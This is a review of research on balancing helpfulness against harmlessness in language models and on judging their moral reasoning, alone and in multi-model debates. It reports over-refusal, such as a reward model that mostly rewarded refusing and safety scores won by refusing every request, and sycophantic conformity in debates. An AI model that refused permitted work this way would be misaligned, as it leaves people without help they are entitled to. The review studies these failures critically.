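The safety results are more worrying. On a set of requests called Do Not Answer, the harmless model was right 89% of the time, but the mixed model kept only 33% of the specialised models' correct choices, compared with 87% on offensive requests. This suggests that joint training preserved the most obvious refusals but often favoured helpfulness over safety elsewhere. The harmless model was no better as a moral judge, because it mostly rewarded refusing. It was right only 6% of the time on one set of requests that a model should answer.

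Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for a cause inside the models. They identified the neurons most active for each objective and switched them off. Switching off the harmless model's harmlessness neurons lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tests. Switching off the helpful model's helpfulness neurons lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points.

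Nearly half of these neurons served both objectives, although the shared ones made up less than 5% of all neurons. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from a specialised model into the mixed model, activity from the helpful model and activity from the harmless model moved its scores in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons in these models. If larger models work the same way, strengthening one value by adjusting its neurons would risk damaging the other.

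### Changing the training step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that OpenAI has reported an "alignment tax", in which improving some desired behaviours made others worse. Their method, RACO, is meant to reduce this tax by changing the direction of each training step.

In a language model with only two adjustable parameters, helpfulness might improve fastest if they change in the direction (4, 0), and confidentiality if they change in the direction (−1, 1). The average, (1.5, 0.5), improves helpfulness but makes confidentiality slightly worse, although other directions, such as (1, 2), would improve both. RACO starts from the weighted average and adds a correction that favours the objective gaining least. In this example, a correction half as long as the average gives roughly (0.94, 1.06), which improves both helpfulness and confidentiality.

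In large models, such corrections can give too much influence to an objective the user cares little about. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7. The cap lowers the 0.7 to 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. RACO learns directly from people's comparisons, without reward models.

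Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted sum, meaning that no small change would improve the sum to a first approximation. RACO may take a better route to a better stopping point, but the user's weights still define a single objective.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of about four billion parameters. The baselines were a plain weighted sum and AMoPO, which adjusts its weights during training. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's answers won between 43% and 79% of comparisons, depending on the model, the weights and the baseline. RACO won less than half the time in six of the 24 settings, and all six gave helpfulness a weight of 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues attribute such results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, whereas RACO gave up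 a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A judge told to rank the values differently might have reversed some of these results.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, think that methods of this kind can be too cautious. A model might have to get worse at one value for a while before it can reach a state that is better overall. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, looks at how much better or worse than expected an answer is on each value. If it is worse on one value but better on the others, the method multiplies the penalty for that value by

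m = 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

S is the weighted gain on the other values, and τ controls how gradually the penalty fades as that gain grows. Suppose a reply scores 1 above expectation on helpfulness and 1.5 below on confidentiality, with equal weights. An ordinary sum gives −0.25, so training would discourage the reply. With τ at 1, m is 0.54 and the total is about 0.10, so training would encourage it. With τ at 0.05, the best of the five settings that Tan and colleagues tried, the penalty practically disappears. The total is then 0.5, and would be the same if the reply scored 10 below expectation on confidentiality.

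Tan and colleagues describe the method as a negotiation in which a dominant coalition can overrule a minority. But with only two values, helpfulness and confidentiality, either can overrule the other, so a reply can escape the penalty for breaching a patient's confidence if it is helpful, or for being unhelpful if it protects that confidence. They prove, under certain assumptions, that this leniency fades as training converges, but concede that it could last a long time in practice. Lapses during training harm no patient, so they matter only if they persist in the finished model.

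| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of helpfulness and harmlessness, rated by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|
| Pareto-lenient consensus | 7.49 |
| Better of two models trained on one objective | 7.13 |
| GAPO, which seeks steps that improve every objective | 7.03 |
| RiC, which puts reward information in the prompt | 6.49 |
| Rewarded soups, which averages separately trained models | 6.18 |

Pareto-lenient consensus had the highest average across both ratings, but a model trained on one objective beat the other three multi-objective methods. Pareto-lenient consensus led single-objective training by 0.36, which is modest given that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 between answers. These results give little reason to think that training on several objectives is better in general.

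### Changing the questions or the finished model

Huang and colleagues trace much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the training questions. When they trained a Llama-3 model on safety comparisons alone, its share of harmless replies rose from 47% to 90%, but its helpfulness win rate fell from 50% to 36%. Training on helpfulness alone lowered the share of harmless replies to 30% and raised the win rate to 68%. Sampling more answers per question, up to 64, did not solve the problem. On questions that were purely about safety, over 30% of the answers received the lowest mark for helpfulness, since a bare request for something dangerous leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and useful.

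Their method, MORA, rewrites such questions when the model's answers do poorly on one value. Another language model merges each question with an ordinary request, and the first model writes several answers to each new version. MORA keeps the version with the widest gap between the best answer that respects the other values and the worst answer that doesn't, and uses these two answers as a training comparison. In the home-care case, a merged question might be "What's wrong with my mother, and what should I buy her this week?" A good answer declines the first part and helps with the second.

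When the researchers trained on both values together, MORA produced 96.5% harmless replies and a 79.1% helpfulness win rate. The strongest baseline, which selects its training comparisons from many sampled answers, scored 94.0% and 70.1%. (The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67, but its two scores average 87.8.) The gain in helpfulness is large, but MORA also replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 new examples, so the result is evidence that its training examples are better and doesn't show that its way of combining values is.

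MORA creates questions that the model can answer well on both values. This is useful because many real requests include a part the assistant can safely help with. But if the daughter asks only for the diagnosis, no answer can both tell her and keep it from her, so the model still needs a priority between the two values.

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity while it answered, without changing its parameters. They studied attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier words. For each head, they trained a simple classifier on its activity to distinguish, for instance, honest from dishonest answers. In Qwen3-8B, the classifiers for fewer than 3% of heads were over 80% accurate for harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty or coherence.

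Suppressing the 15% of attention heads most closely associated with honesty in Llama-3.1-8B cut its honest answers from 61% to 14%, while suppressing the same number of random heads cut them to 41%. To steer a model towards a value, the researchers calculate the difference between a head's average activity on good and bad examples and add a multiple of it as the model writes. They still combine several values with a weighted sum, in this case of these differences, but people can change the weights without retraining the model.

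Steering Llama-3.2-3B towards three values at once raised harmlessness from 47% to 54%, honesty from 57% to 63% and helpfulness from 59% to 65%. On Qwen3-8B, honesty and helpfulness rose, but harmlessness fell from 66% to 60% on one set of questions and from 70% to 66% on another. Two training-based methods did worse than steering, but Ma and colleagues allowed them only one step of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do with full training.

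Ma and colleagues also found that values share components, but with less conflict than in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models. In the heads that served both helpfulness and harmlessness, the directions for the two values were somewhat similar. The two studies examined different components in different kinds of model, so both findings may be right, and the competition between neurons in small reward models may not extend to every language model.

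### What these studies count as harmless

All five studies of helpfulness and harmlessness use other models or standard safety tests to decide whether a reply is harmless.

| Study | Measure of harmlessness |
|---|---|
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Whether the reward model picks the correct answer in standard safety tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Scores from a trained judge model, and GPT-5.1's choice between two answers |
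| Huang and colleagues | Share of harmless replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests |
| Tan and colleagues | Score from a reward model, and a rating by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether Qwen3-30B labels a reply harmless or harmful |

Measures such as AdvBench are reasonable for testing whether a model will help someone build a bomb, but they are poor tests of moral judgement because a model can score well by refusing every request. One of Huang and colleagues' models gave harmless replies 99.8% of the time but had a helpfulness win rate of only 40%.

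They could also miss what is wrong in the home-care case. A reply that tells the daughter her mother's diagnosis may be kind, accurate and free of dangerous instructions, but it is wrong because her mother has not agreed to share it. A judge model that is given only the daughter's question and the reply cannot detect this. The same reply would be harmless if the mother had agreed, so a test of this judgement would have to keep the reply fixed and change the mother's wishes.

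## How reliable are the moral judgements of a single language model?

People often rate a single language model's moral verdicts and reasons at least as highly as a human's. But its answers are less reliable when the wording changes, when relevant facts are mixed with irrelevant ones, or when someone argues back. Most tests score a model by its agreement with human labels, so a high score may only show that it predicts common opinion well.

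### Learning from people's verdicts

Delphi, built by Liwei Jiang and colleagues in 2021, was a single model trained on many people's moral verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but they argue that this is not moral reasoning. They compare it to a system that predicts how people answer maths questions. Such a system would reproduce the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller, and its predictions would be accurate because people make that mistake. A model trained on verdicts could likewise learn that people usually approve of sharing a patient's news with their daughter, and overlook that a particular patient has refused.

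A later hybrid version of Delphi added explicit reasoning to the learned verdicts, an early attempt to supplement one trained model with a second component. Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train ClarifyDelphi to ask clarifying questions about a situation. This matters in the home-care case, where the assistant usually needs to find out what the patient wants before it can judge anything else.

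Rewording a case is a simple way to expose a model that has learned moral verdicts without the reasons for them. Kilov and colleagues report that Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found in 2022 that language models could achieve "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. They also found that rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict. The models they tested are now old, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models still showed stronger versions of people's cognitive biases when making moral decisions.

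### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested six language models on five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why each one matters, combining them into a verdict, and recognising what further information would help. In their first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from earlier research, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. In picking out relevant features, it had an estimated chance of about 58% of beating the human answer. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each case.

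Published cases make the first task easy because their writers have already removed most irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie" that signal the moral issues involved. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In this style, the home-care case might mention the hospital letter between a gas bill and a parcel, without ever using the word "confidential".

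Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than the public at picking out relevant features. Claude's estimated chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53% to 41%. The other three models did about as well as the public, and none of the six differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, though a fall from 53% to 41% is moderate. The professional philosophers who took part did no better than the public on any task. Either ordinary people are just as good at these tasks, or the untrained assessors could not recognise better answers. The researchers acknowledge that writing style may also have influenced the assessors. Newer models may do better, but a test that gives a model only the relevant facts still cannot show whether the model would have noticed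 them.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons rather than which verdict it reaches. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For the home-care case, one criterion might give a model points for noting that the patient has not said what she wants, and another might deduct points for advising the assistant to tell the daughter at once. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks the tested model's thinking trace, the working it produces before its final answer, against the criteria.

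Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases to check that the criteria did not favour particular verdicts. The two sets averaged almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the benchmark suits dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied, 14 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
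| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Explaining how the considerations fit together | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Helping someone to act | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

(The paper's text gives 41.5% for explaining how considerations fit together, but the results in its table average 47.9%.)

The models avoided harmful advice far more reliably than they weighed conflicting considerations, which is the skill that moral dilemmas mostly require. The scoring may partly explain this gap, since a model satisfies a criterion against bad advice just by leaving that advice out. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 32.3% on helping someone to act because it often gave a detached analysis and recommended a compromise without concrete steps. The models' scores correlated only weakly with their results on tests of maths, coding, general reasoning and user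 preference (all between −0.25 and 0.22), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The differences between models are harder to interpret, partly because longer traces satisfy more criteria. In three of the five model families compared by size, the smallest model scored highest, but after a correction for length, the largest did in four of the five. Many commercial developers publish only a summary of a model's thinking, so a low score may partly reflect a short summary. The language model that checks the criteria also makes mistakes, scoring about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human experts.

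MoReBench-Theory, a companion test of 150 cases, measures how well models reason strictly within one ethical theory. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. If one model played every delegate in a moral parliament, it would therefore argue for some theories less well than others, whatever credence the designer gave them.

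### Switching theories in the middle of an answer

A language model may use several ethical theories in one answer even if nobody has told it to represent more than one. To track how this happens, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 short cases in four steps: identify the main issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the reasoning drew on each.

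The dominant theory at each step is the one with the most points, and the drift rate is the fraction of the three transitions between steps in which the dominant theory changes. For example, if a model reasons about the diagnosis case mainly in terms of duty in the first two steps, consequences in the third and duty again in the fourth, the dominant theory changes in two of the three transitions, so the drift rate is 0.67.

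On average, the dominant theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same dominant theory throughout. But many of these changes may have been small. The dominant theory received only 36 points on average, and 30 or fewer in almost half of the steps, so a shift of a few points could make a different theory dominant. All three models shifted towards utilitarianism at the third step, and the researchers accept that the instruction to consider multiple perspectives may have encouraged this.

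It is also unclear whether the switches made sense. A language model rated how well the answers justified them, and the average score was about 0.19 out of 1. Nearly all of that average came from answers without a switch, which automatically scored 1, so answers with switches scored close to 0. Yet human annotators judged 94% of the switches they examined to be logically justified.

To test whether sticking to one theory helps, the researchers ran a separate experiment with six OpenAI models. They varied whether a model had to follow the four steps and whether it had to use a single theory. In the single-theory conditions, they averaged the results across the five theories.

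| Accuracy | Any theories allowed | One theory required |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Only combining set steps with free choice of theories improved accuracy, and this pattern appeared in five of the six models. Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on structured use of several theories and not on consistency. Their main study fits the claim about consistency. Answers that kept to one theory were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those that switched theories at every step, a difference that chance could easily explain.

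"Accuracy" here means matching the labels in three datasets. In Moral Stories, a model picks the action that the dataset presents as moral. In ETHICS, it makes binary judgements, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. In Social Chemistry 101, it rates acts on a five-point scale from very bad to very good, so "bad" is wrong if the label is "very bad". Some of the labels are also poorly balanced. In the virtue questions used in the main study, the correct answer was "trait does not apply" 88% of the time. Always giving that answer would have scored 88%, but the three models scored between 24% and 40%.

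The experiment therefore shows that a certain kind of prompt helped models match these labels, but not that it improved their moral reasoning. A model told to reason as a strict Kantian might give a verdict that a Kantian would endorse and still be marked wrong because most people disagree. This can't be the whole explanation, since requiring one theory made no difference to free-form answers. Still, the four-step prompt raised accuracy by seven points without adding a second model, so a group of models should have to beat a single model that uses a prompt like this.

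The researchers also tried to influence the reasoning of the two models whose internal activity they could access, by shifting that activity in the direction associated with consistent use of one theory. In Qwen, the accuracy advantage of consistent answers grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, while in Llama it fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero. The adjusted models ran at lower numerical precision than the originals, so these small changes are hard to attribute to the adjustment.

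Consistency may matter more when someone argues with the model. The researchers challenged 40 answers from Llama and Qwen with three attempts at persuasion each. The models changed or modified their judgement 88% of the time if their original reasoning had switched theories, and 68% of the time if it had not. Both rates are high, which suggests that the models are poor at holding a verdict under pressure. The difference between the rates is less certain because it comes from only 40 answers. Some of the changes may also have been correct, since an argument about consequences can contain a good reason.

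Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that training with moral rewards made language models more resistant to pressure in simulated agent tasks, most clearly in the largest model. However, the training also lowered that model's accuracy on ETHICS from 78.0% to 66.5%.

### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across a large number of cases.

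*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) first raises what it calls the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. For example, a model may have learned that questions about relatives and diagnoses call for a paragraph on consent. It would then write a sensible paragraph about our patient, but it might write the same one if she had just asked the assistant to ring her daughter with the news.

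Tests designed for people are poor at detecting whether a language model is guessing which answer people want to hear, because models have probably read both the tests and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore ask for new cases that a model cannot pass by guessing this way. They also want testers to repeat each case in different wordings and formats. In one study they cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list.

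A second difficulty is that moral judgements depend on many considerations at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these interact, and that a model must also handle non-moral or irrelevant considerations. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check whether the model responds only to the relevant ones. Such tests require many versions of each case, since three relevant facts and three irrelevant ones, each either present or absent, already give 64.

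*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that needs fewer resources. It generates cases across many moral concerns and social settings, then checks whether a model still identifies the same moral features after changes that should not affect them. It does not use another language model to grade the answers, because that model would itself need the sensitivity being tested. But a model that always overlooked a patient's refusal would also give stable answers, so stability alone does not show moral sensitivity.

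Having the right values is not enough either. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on which values models hold and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice. An assistant might rank confidentiality above everything else and still not realise that recommending a support group to the daughter gives away the diagnosis.

The last difficulty, pluralism, is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures. People also disagree within one culture. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgements of real dilemmas matched people's when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of their views and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values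 substantially reduced the gap, so the narrowness was partly due to the original prompts.

### Scores without an agreed answer

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models.

| What the papers tested | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer | 52 |
| Whether verdicts are consistent across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
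| Whether the reasoning is good | 27 |
| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model recognises that it needs more information | 3 |
| Whether the reasons it gives are really the basis of its verdict | 0 |

The zero in the last row is the most serious gap for a system whose judgements are supposed to include reasons. A model may choose a verdict first and write a plausible justification afterwards, and no test in the 69 papers would have detected this. Snoswell and colleagues were more concerned that nearly all the papers gave models cases with the relevant facts already picked out. The one possible exception was Jiminy Cricket, the set of text adventures in which agents had to find the moral problems themselves.

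They also object to the reference answers, arguing that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so a model has no agreed answer to match. Researchers can create one by combining people's opinions, but the answer then depends on how they combine them, as it did when 100 people ranked the assistant's options.

The resulting scores can be misleading. Suppose 60% of people think the assistant should ask the patient and 40% think it should tell the daughter, so the dataset labels asking as correct. If people divide this way on every question, a thoughtful person chosen at random will match the labels 60% of the time on average, while a model that always predicts the majority view will score 100%. The model is better at predicting what most people think, but its score does not show that it is a better moral judge. A vote among several models could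 likewise raise the score without improving the judgement.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them and treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. These standards suit disputed cases better because a model can meet them without agreeing with the majority. But somebody still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Telling the daughter after her mother has refused would normally be unacceptable under the GMC guidance, but people from a culture in which families manage such news might accept it.

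Reference answers are still useful where nearly everyone agrees, and Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases. A model that approves of obvious cruelty is unfit to advise anyone. But a perfect score on such cases is weak evidence of how the model would handle disputed cases, where people are more likely to want advice.

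## Do several language models judge better together than one?

Groups of language models often reach different moral verdicts from a single model, but there is little evidence that their verdicts are better. Discussion can make models more or less willing to accept harm, and the outcome can depend on which model responds first. On tasks with known answers, a group's advantage often disappears when a single model gets the same amount of computation. The main experiments on moral judgement did not include that comparison.

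### Three ways to build a group

In the simplest design, copies of one model debate. Suppose three copies of the home-care assistant's language model consider whether to tell the daughter about the diagnosis. Each copy writes a verdict with reasons, reads what the other two wrote, and writes a new verdict. They repeat the reading and revising for a fixed number of rounds or until all three agree, and a majority vote can settle any remaining disagreement. Identical copies can disagree because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

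Designers can also give the models different viewpoints, such as rival ethical theories or separate values. These models can debate, as the copies do, or edit and score one another's answers.

In other designs, each model answers independently, and a final model combines the answers into a single reply. If one answer stresses the daughter's need for help and another stresses her mother's privacy, the merged reply might offer help with the shopping and promise to speak to her mother. Merging can keep a good point that only one model made, whereas a vote would discard it. But the final model also determines what gets left out, so the verdict depends heavily on it.

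### Groups that accept more harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested groups of copies of the same model, with no assigned viewpoints. They used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek consensus. Each copy then wrote a reflection, which it was told to assume the others would not see, and gave a final rating. They ran every trial three times.

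A higher rating meant greater willingness to break a moral rule for a larger total benefit. Discussion raised ratings in "personal" dilemmas, where someone has to harm a person directly, for instance by pushing one man to his death to save five. It multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a copy had a 30% chance of rating an act above the neutral 4 when alone, its chance in a group would be about 44%. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch. The effect varied between models. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the shift was significant only in groups of three, and about 5.2 for Gemma 3.

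One discussion printed in the paper shows how ratings can climb. In wartime, a doctor who performs fatal experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. The rating for choosing a child is 2 in the first message and rises to 3, 4 and 5 over the next three, and both copies then stay at 5. The copies learned nothing new about the case, since the original description already included the threat. Each praised the other's last message and added another reason for sympathy, and one eventually described the choice as "moral resilience".

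Human groups also become more utilitarian. Keshmirian and colleagues cite work by Rokosz and colleagues that attributes this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no loss of respect for moral rules. Keshmirian's team gave the language models the same kind of questionnaire, which varies whether the rule and the consequences favour the same choice. The average pattern across the six models resembled the human one, but individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups shifted only where breaking a rule produced the best result, while QwQ groups favoured the best result whether or not it broke a rule. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which suggests they were becoming more approving in general.

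Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the causes differ from those in people, and that some models' judgements give less weight to rules while others' become more impartial. The differences between models support the general conclusion, but the evidence for impartiality is hard to interpret. The paper's text reports that groups endorsed equal concern for everyone more strongly, yet most of its estimates for individual models are negative.

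The experiment also changed several things at once. A copy in a group had more text to read, more chances to reconsider and an instruction to seek consensus, any of which could matter. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem when the question began "Should I...?", because that wording triggered refusals. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on utilitarian answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that letting a single model reason at length first changed which ethical framework it claimed to use, in different directions for different model families. A single copy with six rounds to reconsider might therefore have shifted too. The lack of change in impersonal dilemmas counts against a general effect of the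 wording, but it doesn't rule out an effect that appears only when the harm is direct.

Even if discussion did cause the shift, a more utilitarian verdict isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose a single model gives telling the daughter a rating of 5 when her mother can no longer decide for herself, and 2 when her mother has refused. If a group rates them 6 and 3, it favours disclosure more but is no better at telling the cases apart, because it has moved closer to the right answer in the first case and further from it in the second. A wider gap between the two ratings would show better judgement.

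In *CuriousTogether* (2026), groups shifted the opposite way. On hard questions from the ETHICS dataset, groups tended to call excuses unacceptable, while single agents tended to call them acceptable. The groups were more accurate overall because they were better at spotting unreasonable excuses, but they also rejected some clearly reasonable ones. Part of their advantage may be that strictness suited these questions. Very little disagreement remained by the end of the discussions, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever one is talking to.

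### Who speaks first

The form of a debate can change its verdict even when the models and cases stay the same. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas. They took the cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

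In the parallel format, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each received the other's answer and tried again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
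| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

(The paper's agreement figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%.)

GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached a late agreement in 290 debates. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of those agreements were on its original verdict. Although the two models had equal votes, GPT-4.1's first answer determined nearly all of these outcomes. This matters because GPT-4.1 had cleared the writer of blame in 85% of its first answers, compared with 51% for Gemini.

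In the sequential format, the models took turns and each could read the earlier verdicts. GPT-4.1 became the most compliant. When it answered after Claude, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, but when Claude answered after GPT-4.1, only 40% did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude was almost unaffected. When all three models debated, they agreed on virtually every dilemma. But when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the verdicts cleared the writer, and this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

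A designer could easily choose the speaking order for convenience without realising that it affects who gets the blame. The problem remained even though the models were instructed to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree. When they were told to value consensus as much as correctness, they changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often.

The models in this study were older and lacked extended reasoning, and each debate ran only once. Newer models may be less likely to change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 questions about political and social issues. The models claimed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their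 initial one in over 92% of comparisons. In a separate test, a peer's objection usually made one model rate its earlier reasoning slightly lower, but the model kept the same answer.

The two studies may contrast partly because they asked different questions. In either case, a transcript full of argument is poor evidence that the group weighed the arguments. The models may have agreed because one of them conformed, or argued at length without changing anything.

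### Panels built from different voices

Assigning models to different viewpoints should at least prevent immediate agreement. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a language-model version of the moral parliament, with a delegate for each ethical theory. Each delegate has a generator that writes an answer, a modifier that edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1. Each answer passes from delegate to delegate until all the others have edited it. The evaluators then score the results, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

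In their example, 20 people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian gives more to people who help the group survive, and the virtue ethicist gives more to the weak. After two rounds of editing, one answer gives everybody a portion, puts those in need first and uses what is left to reward useful work. This is a sensible compromise, but the final choice still comes from maximising a weighted sum. Each modifier would also learn from that total, and would get a bonus for winning only if the edited answer stayed close enough to its own theory.

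Ouwerx and colleagues report a 57.3% lower loss than a baseline, but they tested only the scoring, not the parliament. People had scored 60 answers to moral questions under each of the three theories. The researchers showed 40 of these to Claude, Bard and ChatGPT as examples and asked each model to score the other 20 under each theory. The baseline models saw no examples and gave each answer a single score, which was used for all three theories. The total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT. The 57.3% figure is the average of the three percentage reductions.

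The baseline could hardly have won, because it gave one score for all three moral theories. For the claim that lying is acceptable to prevent harm, the human scores were 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. Even the best possible single score, 0.43, has a total squared error of 0.53. The examples also favoured the other method. One model produced all three scores, so the result doesn't show whether delegates who edit and evaluate one another's work reach better decisions.

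Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) built and tested a complete merging system in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*. They trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, each to favour one value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A sixth model combines the five answers into one reply, using a profile of how much the user cares about each value. In the home-care case, that profile would presumably be the daughter's, since she is asking, although the secret is her mother's.

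Their system scored highest, but the score measured how many words and phrases a reply shared with a reference answer. By that measure, "the assistant should not tell her daughter" is very close to "the assistant should tell her daughter". The merging model had also been trained on about 91,000 examples from the same collection as the test, while the rival systems were only prompted. When the researchers used a prompted model instead of a trained one to merge the five answers, the result scored lowest. The success therefore seems to come from training on that collection rather than from combining five moral perspectives.

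*Modular Pluralism* (2024) has the more modest aim of representing different communities' views. It trains six small models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. A larger model can summarise all their comments, follow the comment that best fits a requested value, or answer once for each comment and average the probabilities.

This study did include a single model told to reflect diverse values. One test asked whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the modular system was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% for ChatGPT with the instruction and 60.0% without it. When the test left out the "either" cases, the scores were closer together, at 85.5%, 85.1% and 84.0% respectively. The gains were much larger for Llama 2, a weaker model. The system also came closer to being certain in clear moral cases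 and divided in ambiguous ones. None of these tests measured whether its own moral verdicts were right.

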